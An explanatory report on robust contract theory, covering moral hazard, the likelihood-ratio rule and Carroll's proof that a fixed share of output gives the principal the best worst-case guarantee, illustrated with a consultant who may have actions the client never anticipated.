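# Optimal contracts when the principal does not know what the agent can do

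## Paying for work that cannot be observed

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, pays another, the agent, for work that the principal cannot observe. Employment is the obvious case, but Carroll's *Robust Incentives for Effort* lists others that economists have studied with the same model, including the regulation of monopolies, bank lending and the incentives of politicians. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) adds brands that pay social media influencers and firms that might pay an AI marketing agent by results. In each case, the principal has to decide how pay should depend on results that reflect luck as well as effort.

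The standard theory assumes that the principal knows everything the agent could do, even though she cannot see which of those things he does. In a newer branch, robust contract theory, she knows some of his possible actions, but there may be others. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, proved that under broad conditions, the contract with the best worst-case outcome for the principal pays the agent a fixed share of output. This report describes the standard model first because robust theory changes only what the principal knows.

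### The standard model

Suppose the principal hires the agent as a consultant to solve a problem. She can see whether he solves it, and perhaps how good the solution is, but not how hard he tried. He may stumble on an answer in an afternoon, or fail after a month of diligent work because the problem was too hard. Their interests differ because he makes the effort and she gets the output, and she cannot pay him for effort she cannot observe. Economists call this problem moral hazard.

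In Carroll's model, an action consists of its cost to the agent, *c*, and the probability distribution it produces over output, *y*, which is measured in money. Whether the consultant runs a survey or reads old files matters only if the cost or the odds differ. A contract, *w*, is a rule fixed in advance that sets the agent's pay, *w(y)*, for each level of output. The principal offers the contract, the agent picks an action, and chance determines the output. The principal's payoff is then *y − w(y)*, and the agent's is *w(y) − c*.

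Both parties are risk-neutral, so they care only about expected amounts and value a certain 50 the same as a coin flip that pays 100 or nothing. Pay is also subject to limited liability, which means it cannot fall below a fixed minimum, normally zero. The principal therefore cannot fine the agent for bad results. This minimum matters because without it she could sell the whole enterprise to the agent for a fixed price and leave the choice of effort to him.

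The agent will also accept the contract only if he expects at least as much from it as he could get elsewhere, which is the participation constraint. If his alternative is worth zero and he has a costless action available, limited liability already guarantees this, as Dütting and colleagues point out, because he can sign, do nothing and lose nothing. His rent is his expected pay minus his cost, and he chooses whichever action gives him the largest rent. The principal would like that rent to be as small as possible, but she may have to leave him some to get the action she wants.

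When two actions give the agent the same rent, researchers usually assume that he picks the one the principal prefers. Dütting and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a tiny change in the contract would make him strictly prefer that action.

### Two contracts that look equally good

The consultant can either work or idle. Working costs him 25 and produces output of 0, 100 or 200 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, for a mean of 100. Idling costs him nothing and always produces 0.

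A flat fee fails because the consultant collects it whether or not he works, so he idles. Pay has to vary with output. The principal could offer him a 25% share, which pays 0, 25 or 50. If he works, he expects 25% of 100, or 25, which just covers his cost. She could instead offer a bonus of 100 only if output reaches 200. This happens a quarter of the time when he works, so he again expects 25. Under either contract, his rent is zero whether he works or idles, and he breaks the tie in the principal's favor by working. On average, she gets 100 in output, pays 25 and keeps 75.

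Working creates a surplus of 100 − 25 = 75, and the principal already receives all of it. No contract can do better, because the agent's rent cannot be negative when idling takes no effort and pay never falls below zero.

However, many contracts achieve this. A contract that paid 50 for an output of 100 and nothing for an output of 200 would also give the consultant an expected 25 and leave the principal 75. He would earn less for a better result, but if working and idling are the only two actions, this contract works as well as the others. The example as it stands gives no reason to prefer any one of the share, the bonus and this contract to the other two.

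### Paying for evidence of effort

In richer examples the standard theory does choose. Suppose the principal wants the agent to take a costly action *H* and not a cheaper action *L*, and consider what happens when she promises one extra unit of money at some output *y*. Write *p<sub>H</sub>(y)* and *p<sub>L</sub>(y)* for the probabilities of that output under the two actions. The promise costs her *p<sub>H</sub>(y)* in expectation if the agent does what she wants. It makes *H* more attractive to him by *p<sub>H</sub>(y)*, but it makes *L* more attractive too, by *p<sub>L</sub>(y)*. Per unit of expected spending, she therefore buys an incentive of

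1 − *p<sub>L</sub>(y)* / *p<sub>H</sub>(y)*.

The likelihood-ratio rule takes its starkest form under risk neutrality, limited liability and two known actions. The best way to induce the costlier action is then to pay only at the output where the likelihood ratio, *p<sub>H</sub>(y)* / *p<sub>L</sub>(y)*, is largest. That output most strongly indicates that the agent took the costlier action, so paying there creates the most incentive per dollar of expected pay.

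Dütting and colleagues consider an agent with three possible actions and an output of 0, 1 or 7. Idling costs nothing and yields 0. Middling effort costs 1 and yields 1 or 7 with equal probability. High effort costs 2 and yields 7 with probability 5/6 and 1 with probability 1/6. An output of 7 is 5/3 as likely under high effort as under middling effort, while an output of 1 is only 1/3 as likely, so paying for an output of 1 would mostly reward middling effort. The best contract pays 3 for an output of 7 and nothing otherwise. The agent then expects to earn 2.5 from high effort, at a cost of 2, and 1.5 from middling effort, at a cost of 1. Both leave him a rent of 0.5, and he chooses high effort. The principal keeps 3.5 of an expected output of 6, whereas paying him a fixed share of output would leave her at most 3. The agent earns a rent because middling effort also yields 7 half the time,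 so the principal cannot reward high effort without partly rewarding middling effort.

Most of the early literature assumed a risk-averse agent, who dislikes having all his pay ride on one outcome. The same expression governs his contract. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, gives the condition for the two-action case as

1/*u′(w(y))* = λ + μ[1 − *p<sub>L</sub>(y)* / *p<sub>H</sub>(y)*],

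where *u′* is the value to the agent of a little more money, and λ and μ are positive numbers that reflect how tightly the participation constraint and the need for incentives bind. If μ were zero, pay would be flat and the principal would carry all the risk. With μ positive, pay rises above that flat level at outputs that speak for high effort and falls below it at outputs that speak against, by more when the evidence is stronger. Holmström remarks on how strange this is. The principal designed the contract so that the agent would choose high effort, so she already knows what he did, yet the best contract treats output as if she were a statistician trying to find out.

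The rule also explains why the share and the bonus tied in the consultant example. An idle consultant cannot produce 100 or 200, so either output proves that the consultant worked, and it makes no difference how the principal divides the pay between the two outputs.

### What the principal has to know

To write a contract that pays for evidence, the principal has to know what counts as evidence. In *Moral hazard and observability*, an early statement of the rule, Holmstrom (1979) called the optimal contract "crucially dependent" on the distribution of output and its relation to the action. He noted that one can easily construct cases in which the best pay schedule curves upward, curves downward, runs straight or has two peaks. Poblete Lavanchy and Spulber (2012), in *The form of incentive contracts*, found a similar sensitivity under risk neutrality and limited liability. They define a ratio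 that measures the return to incentives in each random state. The best contract is debt if this ratio rises with the state, and a bonus with a cap if it falls. Under debt, the agent owes a fixed sum and keeps the rest. Debt therefore rewards the agent at the top of the range, where a cap cuts the reward off, so a principal who is wrong about whether the ratio rises or falls gets the shape of the contract backwards.

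Under the best contract, pay does not always rise with output. Holmström's lecture describes a business with good and bad times, in which a fairly high output can be a sign that times were good and the agent slacked. The best contract then pays him less for that output than for a lower one that suggests hard work in bad times, so he would destroy some output if he could do it unnoticed.

Small errors in the principal's beliefs also matter. Suppose the consultant's true probabilities are 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5 rather than the 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 the principal believes. Mean output is still 100, but the bonus of 100 is now worth only 20 to him, less than his cost of 25, so he idles and she gets nothing. The 25% share still pays him 25 on average, because its expected value depends only on mean output. This favours the share, although a mistake about the mean or his cost would hurt it too.

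### One action missing from the list

So far the principal has known what the agent can do, even when she was wrong about the odds. Carroll considers such complete knowledge unrealistic, and it is easy to find examples of agents using an option that the contract's designer left out. Holmström describes a salesperson who gets a bonus for reaching a monthly target. If she is far short of the target as the month ends, or has already reached it, she may push sales into the next month to get a head start on the next bonus. The bonus would work well if she could choose only how hard to sell, but it works badly when she can also choose when to record the sale.

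The consultant has a similar trick that the client never thought of. He can send the client an old report written for somebody else, at no cost to himself. The report is almost always useless, but one time in a hundred it fits the problem perfectly and is worth 200.

| Action | Cost | Expected output | Agent's rent, 25% share | Principal's profit, 25% share | Agent's rent, bonus | Principal's profit, bonus |
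|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 25 | 100 | 0 | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| Idling | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sending an old report | 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1 | 1 |

Under both contracts, the consultant is better off sending the old report than working, so he sends it. The client had expected 75. She now expects 1.50 under the share contract and 1 under the bonus contract, and if the chance of a lucky fit were one in ten thousand, she would get almost nothing under either. The example follows Carroll's proof, in which a costless action with poor output has a small chance of producing the best-paid result, just large enough to tempt the agent. The client loses because the consultant sends the old report instead of doing the work, even though the report is on average slightly better for her than idling.

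The contracts would still fail if they paid slightly more, so that the consultant was no longer indifferent. Raising the share to 26% or the bonus to 104 would give him a rent of 1 from working. But an old report that fits one time in fifty would earn him 1.04 under the share and 2.08 under the bonus, so he would still send it. The principal would be left with 2.96 or 1.92, respectively.

If the principal learns about the old report, she can add it to the list of actions and solve the problem again. The likelihood-ratio rule then gives a definite answer, because an old report (in the original one-in-a-hundred version) sometimes produces 200 but never 100, so only an output of 100 proves that the consultant worked. The best contract is now the perverse one from earlier, which pays 50 for an output of 100 and nothing for 200. It is the only contract that restores her profit to 75. But a different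 costless action with a small chance of producing 100 would defeat this contract in the same way, and a consultant who found a full solution would have a strong reason to hand over only half of it, since the full solution pays nothing.

Each repair depends on the new list of the agent's possible actions being complete. A principal who doubts that any list will be complete needs a way to choose a contract based on the actions she is sure of, while allowing that the agent may have others.

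## Judging a contract by its worst case

Carroll writes *A<sub>0</sub>* for the set of actions the principal knows the agent has and *A* for the set he really has. The agent knows *A*, but the principal knows only that it contains *A<sub>0</sub>*, and she has no probabilities for what else might be in it. For the consultant, *A<sub>0</sub>* consists of working and idling, and *A* may also include the old report, a brilliant new method or both.

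Her guarantee from a contract *w* is

*V(w)* = inf *V(w | A)*, over all sets *A* that contain *A<sub>0</sub>*,

where *V(w | A)* is her expected profit when the agent has the set *A* and picks the action that is best for him. The maxmin criterion tells her to choose the contract with the largest guarantee, so that she maximizes her minimum. The definition uses an infimum ("inf") because profit can approach its lowest level without ever reaching it. Under the 25% share, for example, the client's profit shrinks toward zero as the old report becomes less likely to fit, so her guarantee is zero. Yet if the chance were exactly zero, the consultant would break the tie by working, and she would earn 75.

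Since every action includes its cost, this definition also covers some uncertainty about costs. If the client knows that the work costs the consultant at most 25, a cheaper way of doing it is another action that *A* might contain. If the work might cost him 40, she can't list it at 25, and a guarantee based on that figure is invalid.

Other research studies principals who are uncertain about different things. A principal may know every action the agent can take but not the actions' costs, or not how likely each output is. With several agents, she may not know what they believe about one another. The best contract for one of these problems may be a bad one for another.

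### What the criterion assumes

The principal has to be right that the agent can take the actions in *A<sub>0</sub>*, and at least one of those actions must have an expected output greater than its cost. Otherwise the agent might have no action worth its cost, and no contract could guarantee the principal a profit.

The principal also relies on the agent's self-interest, so a terrible action hurts her only if her own contract makes it attractive to him. The worst case is over what the agent can do, and doesn't include mistakes or spite. Carroll keeps the usual assumption that the agent breaks ties in the principal's favor. He admits that this may seem at odds with a worst-case model, but defends it as shorthand for a contract that comes with a recommended action. Other tie-breaking rules give essentially the same results, although the principal may then only get close to the best guarantee.

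A less obvious premise is that the principal has probabilities over the outcomes of each action, though she has none over action sets. The client has never thought of the old report, yet the calculation uses its average output of 2 and assumes that she and the consultant would agree on the odds. If she were as pessimistic about luck as she is about action sets, she would have to value working at zero, since it produces nothing a quarter of the time, and no contract could guarantee her anything.

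The principal assigns probabilities to the outcomes of an action, but not to the sets of actions the agent might have. Carroll suggests that the risk in an action comes from physical events, which may be fairly familiar, whereas a whole set of possible actions is too abstract to reason about in probabilities. He concedes that the formal axioms behind maxmin decisions would not by themselves explain why she treats the two differently. The premise is reasonable for a consultant whose methods are unknown but whose kind of problem is well understood, and harder to defend when the unknown action is a gamble on something nobody has tried.

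### Three other ways to choose

Suppose the client will offer a share of either 30% or 50%, and that she can narrow what the consultant can do to three possibilities. He may have only the known actions. He may have those and a shortcut that costs him nothing and always produces 20. Or he may have the known actions and a breakthrough method that costs him 60 and always produces 400.

| What the consultant can do | Best attainable profit | Profit, 30% share | Profit, 50% share |
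|---|---|---|---|
| Work or idle | 75 | 70 | 50 |
| Work, idle or take the shortcut | 75 | 14 | 50 |
| Work, idle or use the breakthrough | 340 | 280 | 200 |

The second column gives what the client could earn if she knew the consultant's actions and could write any contract. In the second row, for example, she would pay a quarter of output when output is 100 or 200 and nothing when it is 20. Under the 30% share, the consultant takes the shortcut because it gives him a rent of 6, while working gives him 5. Under the 50% share, working gives him 25 and the shortcut 10, so he works.

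A maxmin client picks the 50% share because her lowest profit is 50 with it and 14 with the 30% share. She would make the same choice if the breakthrough produced 4,000, because the breakthrough is not her worst case.

The standard alternative is a prior, which assigns a probability to each row. If the client thinks the three rows are equally likely, the 30% share earns her about 121 on average and the 50% share earns 100, so she offers 30%. If she puts 80% on the shortcut and 10% on each of the others, the averages are 46 and 65, so she offers 50%. The prior lets her use everything she believes, including the hope of a breakthrough. But a prior is hard to write down when it must cover every conceivable set of actions instead of three rows, and her answer could depend heavily on numbers she made up.

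She could instead choose the share that minimizes her largest possible regret. Regret is the gap between what she could have earned had she known what the consultant could do and what she does earn. The largest regret is 61 under the 30% share (in the row with the shortcut) and 140 under the 50% share (in the row with the breakthrough), so she offers 30%. This criterion takes good opportunities into account but ignores how likely they are, so a sufficiently lucrative one can determine her choice even if it is far-fetched.

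The last alternative takes the client's profit as a fraction of the best attainable surplus, rather than as a difference, as regret does. In this example, the best attainable surplus equals the best attainable profit. The 30% share earns her only 19% of it in the worst row, while the 50% share never earns her less than 59%, so she offers 50%. By this measure, losing 140 out of 340 is less serious than losing 61 out of 75.

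Regret and ratios are most useful where worst-case profit gives no guidance. *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting* (Carroll 2018), a survey of the field, describes a seller who knows only that a buyer's value for a good lies between 0 and 1. The worst case is a value of 0, whatever the price, so every price guarantees the same profit. The prices do differ in regret. A price of 1/2 limits regret to 1/2, and the seller can reduce it further by drawing the price at random.

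Hurwicz and Shapiro (1978) met the same difficulty in what seems to be the earliest contracting model of this kind. The agent's cost of effort is quadratic, with a coefficient *k* that the principal does not know. If *k* is huge, hardly any surplus exists, so she cannot guarantee herself a profit. She can still guarantee a ratio. Suppose that output equals effort *e*, which costs the agent *ke*²/2. Under a share α he chooses *e* = α/*k*, which leaves her α(1 − α)/*k*. The largest possible surplus is 1/(2*k*). Her profit is therefore a fraction

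2α(1 − α)

of that surplus, and *k* has dropped out. The fraction is largest at α = 1/2, where she gets half of the surplus for every *k*. This calculation compares only linear contracts, but Hurwicz and Shapiro proved that no other contract guarantees a better ratio. Chassang (2013) also found a linear contract best under a ratio criterion, for a different class of environments in which the surplus can again be arbitrarily small.

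The closest result for regret concerns unknown costs. In *Regret-Minimizing Contracts*, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Marchesi (2024) studied a principal who knows the agent's actions and the odds of each output but has only a set of possible costs, where δ measures her uncertainty. They proved that deterministic contracts, which set pay without a lottery, can keep regret to the order of √δ when δ is small. In some problems, even a menu of randomized contracts for the agent to choose from cannot improve on that order.

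The method is to take an ordinary contract and add a small fraction ε of the principal's own profit to the agent's pay at every output. A rough calculation shows where the square root comes from. Suppose each true cost is within δ of the assumed one. Under the original contract, the agent could then gain at most 2δ by switching away from the action the principal planned for. With the added pay, he also loses ε times any profit she loses from the switch, so he will not make a switch that costs her more than 2δ/ε. The added pay costs her about a fraction ε of her profit. With ε = √δ, both losses are of order √δ.

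The claim that "deterministic contracts suffice" therefore applies to the hardest problems at a given level of uncertainty. Bernasconi and colleagues show that in particular problems a lottery or a menu can achieve noticeably lower regret, and that neither is always better than the other. A plain share of output does not suffice in their setting, although the added fraction of profit works on the same principle.

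### Objections to designing for the worst case

Carroll shows that every guarantee stays the same if the principal considers only *A<sub>0</sub>* itself and *A<sub>0</sub>* with one more action. This weakens the most common complaint, that the worst case is too far-fetched to plan for, because the guarantees do not depend on absurd sets in which the consultant has thousands of tricks. For the 50% share, the worst case needs only a costless action that produces 200 slightly more than a quarter of the time. The consultant takes it because it pays him slightly more than his rent of 25 from working, and the client earns about 25 instead of the 50 she expected. An action half as productive as honest work is hardly absurd, though it is odd that it costs him nothing. The result does require that the extra action could be anything, however. Carroll would not expect his results to hold if the principal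 considered only actions close to those she already knows.

A related complaint is that real people rarely maximize their worst-case profit. In his survey, Carroll answers that they also rarely have complete priors and maximize expected profit, and that real decisions lie between the two. He prefers to treat the guarantee as a property of the contract, which may help explain why people use the contract even if nobody solved a maxmin problem to find it. Brooks and Du (2025) defend worst cases differently in *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, which studies what the participants in a mechanism know. They argue that the environments that are worst for the designer tend to lead to simple mechanisms that also perform well in other environments.

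These replies make the criterion defensible, but they don't show that a particular client should adopt it. If working and idling are the consultant's only options, the client earns 50 by offering a 50% share, but would have earned 75 by offering 25%. Whether she should give up 25 for protection against unknown actions depends on how likely she thinks those actions are, and the criterion was supposed to spare her that judgment.

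The worst-case criterion also causes problems in games and in decisions made over time. Carroll points out that when several players each face this kind of uncertainty, standard equilibrium analysis assumes that each is unsure of the environment but certain that the others share that uncertainty. In dynamic problems, a planner who uses the criterion may not want to carry out the plan she made earlier.

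A nonlinear contract can tie with a linear one. Suppose that an output of 20 is possible, but neither working nor idling ever produces it. Compare the 50% share with a contract that pays half of every output except 20, for which it pays nothing. Under both contracts, the client keeps at least as much as she pays at every output, and the consultant can secure a rent of 25 by working, so he never chooses an action that pays him less than 25 on average. Both contracts therefore guarantee the client at least 25, and the costless action described above limits her to 25 under both. Carroll rules out such ties by assuming full support, which means that every known action except idling can produce every output. Under this assumption, only linear contracts are optimal.

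An obvious way to break ties is to reject any dominated option, meaning one for which some alternative does at least as well in every case and better in some. Börgers, Li and Wang (2024), in *Undominated Mechanisms*, apply this test to an auction with two bidders. Each bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 1, but the seller does not know how the two values are correlated. Earlier work had found that, within a standard class of auctions, a second-price auction with a random reserve price gives the best guarantee. The higher bidder in this auction pays the larger of the other bid and the reserve. If both bidders have a value of 0.3, the reserve is low enough for a sale 40% of the time, so expected revenue is 0.12. Börgers and colleagues raise the chance of a sale to 80% when both values are 0.3, and by as much as the bidders' incentives allow when the two values are equal at any other level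 up to 0.75. Expected revenue when both values are 0.3 doubles to 0.24, and it does not fall for any other pair of values. The original auction is therefore dominated, so a seller would have no reason to use it even though it is optimal by the maxmin criterion. They find that an auction that minimizes regret is also dominated, so the flaw is not unique to maxmin.

Börgers made a broader version of this point in 2017, for a setting where the designer does not know the bidders' beliefs. He showed that every mechanism in which honest reporting is each bidder's best strategy, whatever the others do, is dominated by some other mechanism, even where earlier work had used the maxmin criterion to justify such mechanisms. Carroll accepts that in such cases the criterion has not really singled out the simpler mechanism, but he thinks one can often still learn something from its having the best guarantee.

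Dominance cannot settle every tie, and neither of the consultant's two contracts dominates the other. If he has a costless action that produces 20 or 400 with equal probability, the client earns 105 under the plain share and 110 under the contract that pays nothing for 20. If instead his extra action produces 20 or 200 with equal probability and costs him 28, he takes it only under the plain share, so the client earns 55 under that contract and 50 under the other. Kambhampati (2025) proposes a finer rule in *Proper Robustness and the Efficiency of Monopoly Screening*, for a seller who does not know her buyer's type. The seller ranks mechanisms by their worst case first, and uses further, lower-priority beliefs about the buyer only to separate those that tie.

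The most damaging objection is that a guarantee may hold on the assumed set and fail just outside it. A seller who is sure that a buyer values her good at either 2 or 3 can guarantee herself 2 by charging 2. But if the buyer's value is really 1.99, she sells nothing. *Robust Robustness* (Ball and Kattwinkel 2024) shows that many of the maxmin mechanisms in the literature have this weakness. Each is designed for a set of possible probability distributions, and its guarantee fails at distributions arbitrarily close to that set. The worst-case distribution often puts all its probability on a few points, which makes the mechanism simple but fragile. Ball and Kattwinkel propose enlarging the set slightly to include all nearby distributions, then solving the problem again. They also identify some commonly used sets for which no guarantee has this weakness.

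Their results are about sets of distributions, so they do not directly settle the case of unknown actions, where the corresponding mistake would be a small error in *A<sub>0</sub>*. If working produces an average of 98 instead of 100, the consultant's rent under a 50% share falls from 25 to 24, and so does the client's guarantee. Under a 25% share, the same error would lead the consultant to idle, because he would earn less from working than it costs him. If he cannot do the work at all, even the 50% share guarantees the client nothing.

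## Why a fixed share of output gives the best guarantee

The 50% share protects the client because any action that leaves her with little also pays the consultant little. Carroll used this observation to prove that when the agent may have actions the principal has never thought of, no contract gives the principal a better guarantee than the best linear contract.

### What a share guarantees

Take the lowest possible output to be zero, and write *R(w)* for the agent's best rent from the known actions under a contract *w*. A linear contract pays *w(y)* = α*y*, where the share α lies between 0 and 1, and leaves the principal (1 − α)*y*. At every output she therefore keeps a fixed multiple of what the agent gets:

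*y − w(y)* = [(1 − α)/α] · *w(y)*.

The agent's true set of actions contains the known ones, so whatever he picks must give him a rent of at least *R(w)*. His cost is never negative, so his expected pay is at least as large as his rent. The principal's expected profit is therefore at least

[(1 − α)/α] · *R(w)*.

Walton and Carroll (2022), in *A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models*, give the example of an agent who receives a quarter of output and has a known action that would earn him 1,500 after costs. He will choose a different action only if it earns him at least as much, so his pay will be at least 1,500. The principal keeps three times what he is paid, so she can count on at least 4,500 whatever else he can do.

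Chassang derived the same bound in 2013. For any share worth considering, the bound is also exact. The agent would choose an unknown action over the known ones if it cost nothing and paid him slightly more than *R(w)*, and that action could leave the principal with barely more than the bound.

In the consultant example, working gives him a rent of 100α − 25, which leads to the following guarantees.

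| Share | Consultant's rent from working | Client's profit if he can only work or idle | Client's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| 30% | 5 | 70 | 11.67 |
| 40% | 15 | 60 | 22.50 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 60% | 35 | 40 | 23.33 |
| 75% | 50 | 25 | 16.67 |
| 100% | 75 | 0 | 0 |

A larger share raises the agent's rent from working, so an unknown action has to pay him more before he will switch to it. But it leaves the client a smaller multiple of his pay. With a 25% share, she keeps three times what he gets, but his rent is zero, so she is guaranteed nothing. With a 100% share, his rent is 75, but she keeps none of the output.

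### Why no other contract does better

Suppose the client instead offers a retainer of 10, and raises the pay to 40 if output is 100 and to 110 if output is 200. If the consultant works, he expects 50 and has a rent of 25, the same as under the 50% share. Carroll's proof turns any contract like this one into a linear contract without lowering the guarantee at any step. The proof leaves aside contracts that guarantee no profit, or less than the principal could guarantee by paying nothing, because other contracts guarantee more.

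We can find the worst case by plotting the contract's three points, (0, 10), (100, 40) and (200, 110), on a graph with output on the horizontal axis and pay on the vertical axis. Every action leads to the three outputs with some probabilities, so its expected output and expected pay give a point in the triangle with those corners. (With more possible outputs, the triangle becomes the convex hull of the contract, the smallest convex shape that contains all its points.) The consultant will not take an action with expected pay below 25, because working already gives him a rent of 25. But he will take any action with expected pay even slightly above 25 if it costs him nothing.

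The client's profit is output minus pay, so her worst case lies on the left edge of the triangle, where output is lowest for a given level of pay. Her profit grows further up that edge because output rises faster than pay, so her worst case is the point *Q*, where the edge reaches a height of 25. Expected output there is 30 and expected pay is 25, which leaves her a profit of 5. A costless action that produces 200 slightly more than 15% of the time, and otherwise nothing, brings her arbitrarily close to *Q*, so the contract guarantees her only 5.

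Now extend the left edge into a line. It has the equation *w′(y)* = 10 + 0.5*y*, and no point of the contract lies above it. For an output of 100, the line is at 60 and the contract pays 40. In the general case Carroll draws a support line, which touches the convex hull at *Q* and has the whole contract on or below it:

*w(y)* ≤ α*y* + β for every output *y*.

Such a line exists because *Q* lies on the boundary of the hull. Its slope α must be less than 1. Along a line with slope 1 the principal's profit would be the same at every output, and it cannot be positive at an output of zero. Rearranging the inequality gives

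*y − w(y)* ≥ [(1 − α)*w(y)* − β]/α.

This inequality has the same form as the relation between profit and pay under a fixed share, except that it includes a constant and gives only a lower bound on profit. Expected pay is at least *R(w)*, so the principal's expected profit is at least [(1 − α)*R(w)* − β]/α. This bound equals her guarantee because *Q* lies on the line. In the example, profit is at least pay minus 20, and expected pay is at least 25, so expected profit is at least 5. Even a nonlinear contract therefore gets its guarantee from a linear relation between the principal's profit and the agent's pay.

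The next step is to offer the line itself as the contract. It pays at least as much as the old contract at every output, so it respects limited liability and the agent's rent from the known actions cannot fall. Profit and pay now satisfy the relation with equality, so the guarantee becomes [(1 − α)*R(w′)* − β]/α, which is at least as large as before. The consultant's rent from working rises from 25 to 35, and the client's guarantee rises from 5 to 15. She gets 10 less if he works, but her guarantee improves because he will now choose an unknown action only if it pays him more than 35, and under the new contract any action that pays him that much also produces more for her.

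The last step is to remove the constant β, which is the consultant's retainer of 10. He receives it whatever he does, so it doesn't affect his choice of action. Without it, the contract is a 50% share and the client's guarantee is 25.

| | Original contract | Line through *Q* | Line without the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for an output of 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Pay for an output of 100 | 40 | 60 | 50 |
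| Pay for an output of 200 | 110 | 110 | 100 |
| Consultant's rent from working | 25 | 35 | 25 |
| Client's profit if he works | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Client's guarantee | 5 | 15 | 25 |

A best linear contract exists because the formula for the guarantee varies continuously with the share between 0 and 1, and so reaches a maximum. No nonlinear contract can beat that maximum, because the steps above would turn it into a linear contract that also beat it.

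A more obvious strategy would have been to find the single worst set of actions and show that no contract earns more than 25 against it. Carroll shows that this cannot work, because the worst set depends on the contract. Under the 50% share, the client fears a costless action that produces 200 just over a quarter of the time. If she knew the consultant had that action, she could pay him nothing, let him take it and keep about 50. Whenever the best share is above zero, a principal who learned the agent's actions before writing the contract could always beat her best guarantee by at least some fixed amount, whatever the actions turned out to be. (The same gap is why choosing the contract at random might help her.)

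### When only linear contracts are best

The proof also shows why only linear contracts are optimal under full support. If a contract is not a straight line, the support line pays more than the contract for at least one output. Under full support, the agent's preferred known action sometimes produces that output, so replacing the contract with the line strictly raises his rent and, with it, the principal's guarantee. In the example, the line added 20 to the pay for an output of 100, which working produces half the time, so the consultant's rent rose by 10.

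By contrast, the contract that pays half of every output except 20 gives the same guarantee as the 50% share. Working never produces an output of 20, so making the contract linear does not change the consultant's rent.

### The best share

Suppose the known action that matters has mean output *m* and cost *c*. Under a share α it gives the agent a rent of α*m* − *c*, so the principal's guarantee is

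[(1 − α)/α] · (α*m* − *c*) = *m* + *c* − α*m* − *c*/α.

A larger share increases the term α*m* and reduces the term *c*/α. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best share and the guarantee it gives are

α = √(*c*/*m*) and (√*m* − √*c*)².

For the consultant, *m* is 100 and *c* is 25. The best share is √(25/100) = 1/2, and the guarantee is (10 − 5)² = 25, compared with the 75 the principal could earn if she knew he had no other actions.

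The principal needs to know very little to find this share, because the formula does not use the probabilities of the separate outputs, on which the likelihood-ratio rule depends. In his summary of the theory for readers outside economics, Carroll uses an action with a mean output of 90 and a cost of 10, and notes that the exact distribution does not matter. He offers the agent a third of output, which guarantees the principal 40. A third is also the best share under the formula in this case.

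At the best share α, the guarantee is (1 − α)/(1 + α) of the known surplus, *m* − *c*. The consultant's client is sure of a third of the surplus of 75. If his work cost him 1 instead of 25, the best share would be 10% and she could count on 81 out of a surplus of 99. If it cost him 81, she would have to offer 90% and could count on only 1 out of 19. The client is therefore guaranteed most of the surplus when effort costs little compared with what it produces, and very little of it when effort costs nearly as much as it produces.

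When the principal knows several actions, she applies the formula to the one with the largest √*m* − √*c*, which need not be the one with the largest surplus. Suppose the consultant could also do a more thorough job, which costs him 82 and produces 196 on average. The thorough job creates a surplus of 114, against 75 for ordinary work. But √196 − √82 is about 4.94, slightly less than the 5 for ordinary work, so the client should still offer 50%, and the consultant would choose ordinary work. She would have to give him too much of the output to make him prefer the thorough job. If the thorough job cost him 81, the two actions would tie at 5, and shares of 50% and about 64% would both be optimal.

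### A bonus with the same expected pay

Instead of the 50% share, the client could offer a bonus of 200, paid only if output reaches 200. Working produces 200 a quarter of the time, so the consultant expects 50 under either contract and has a rent of 25. A client who believed the consultant could only work or idle would expect to keep 50 either way.

The bonus guarantees the client nothing. Suppose the consultant has a costless action that produces 200 slightly more than one time in eight and nothing otherwise. It earns him just over 25 under the bonus, so he takes it. The client usually gets no output, and when she does get 200, she pays him all of it. Under the share, the same action would earn him about 12.50, so he would keep working.

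A smaller bonus does not help much. The best bonus of this kind is about 141 and guarantees her about 4.30. A linear contract would give her the same guarantee, (√50 − √25)², if working cost 25 and produced only 50 on average. Half of the consultant's expected output comes from results of 100, but the bonus pays him nothing for those results, so they don't count when he compares working with something else.

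The comparison is one case of a general rule that, for any contract, some fixed share of output guarantees the principal at least as much. Carroll proves this with a shorter argument that Lucas Maestri suggested. Take the known action the agent would choose under the original contract, and set the share so that his expected pay for that action is the same. If the agent takes an action with at least as much expected output under the share, the principal keeps at least what she expected from the known action. Suppose instead that he takes an unknown action with only a fraction λ of the known action's expected output. The agent might instead have had an action with the same cost as the unknown one that yields the known action's output distribution with probability λ and nothing otherwise. Under the original contract, this action would pay him at least as much as the unknown action pays under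 the share, and it would leave the principal no better off, so the original contract cannot guarantee her more than the share does.

Maestri's argument is quicker, but Carroll prefers the support-line argument because it is easier to extend to contracts that depend on several measures of performance and shows almost at once why full support rules out ties.

### What each assumption does

The proof relies on a rich set of possible unknown actions. *Q* lies on the edge of the triangle only because an unknown action might mix the outputs in any proportion. Suppose the client were sure that any method she had not thought of could produce 0 or 100 but never 200. A bonus of slightly more than 100 for an output of 200 would then guarantee her almost 75, because only working could earn it, while the best share would still guarantee her 25. The case for sharing output is therefore weak when the principal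 knows that some result is hard to produce without doing the intended work.

When the agent is an organization, richness alone does not ensure that a linear contract is best. Richness, as Walton and Carroll define it, means that if a contract might lead to some distribution of output, it might also lead to any other distribution with the same expected output and a higher expected payment. Suppose the client hires a firm whose manager knows no more than she does about what the staff can do, and the manager also plans for the worst case. Richness still holds, but a linear contract may not be the client's best choice. Walton and Carroll call the missing condition responsiveness. Suppose the principal changes the contract so that every distribution that might have resulted now pays more, while some distribution that would not have resulted pays less. Under responsiveness, the distribution that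 now pays less still does not result. A single agent who maximizes his own rent always meets this condition, but the firm in the example may not.

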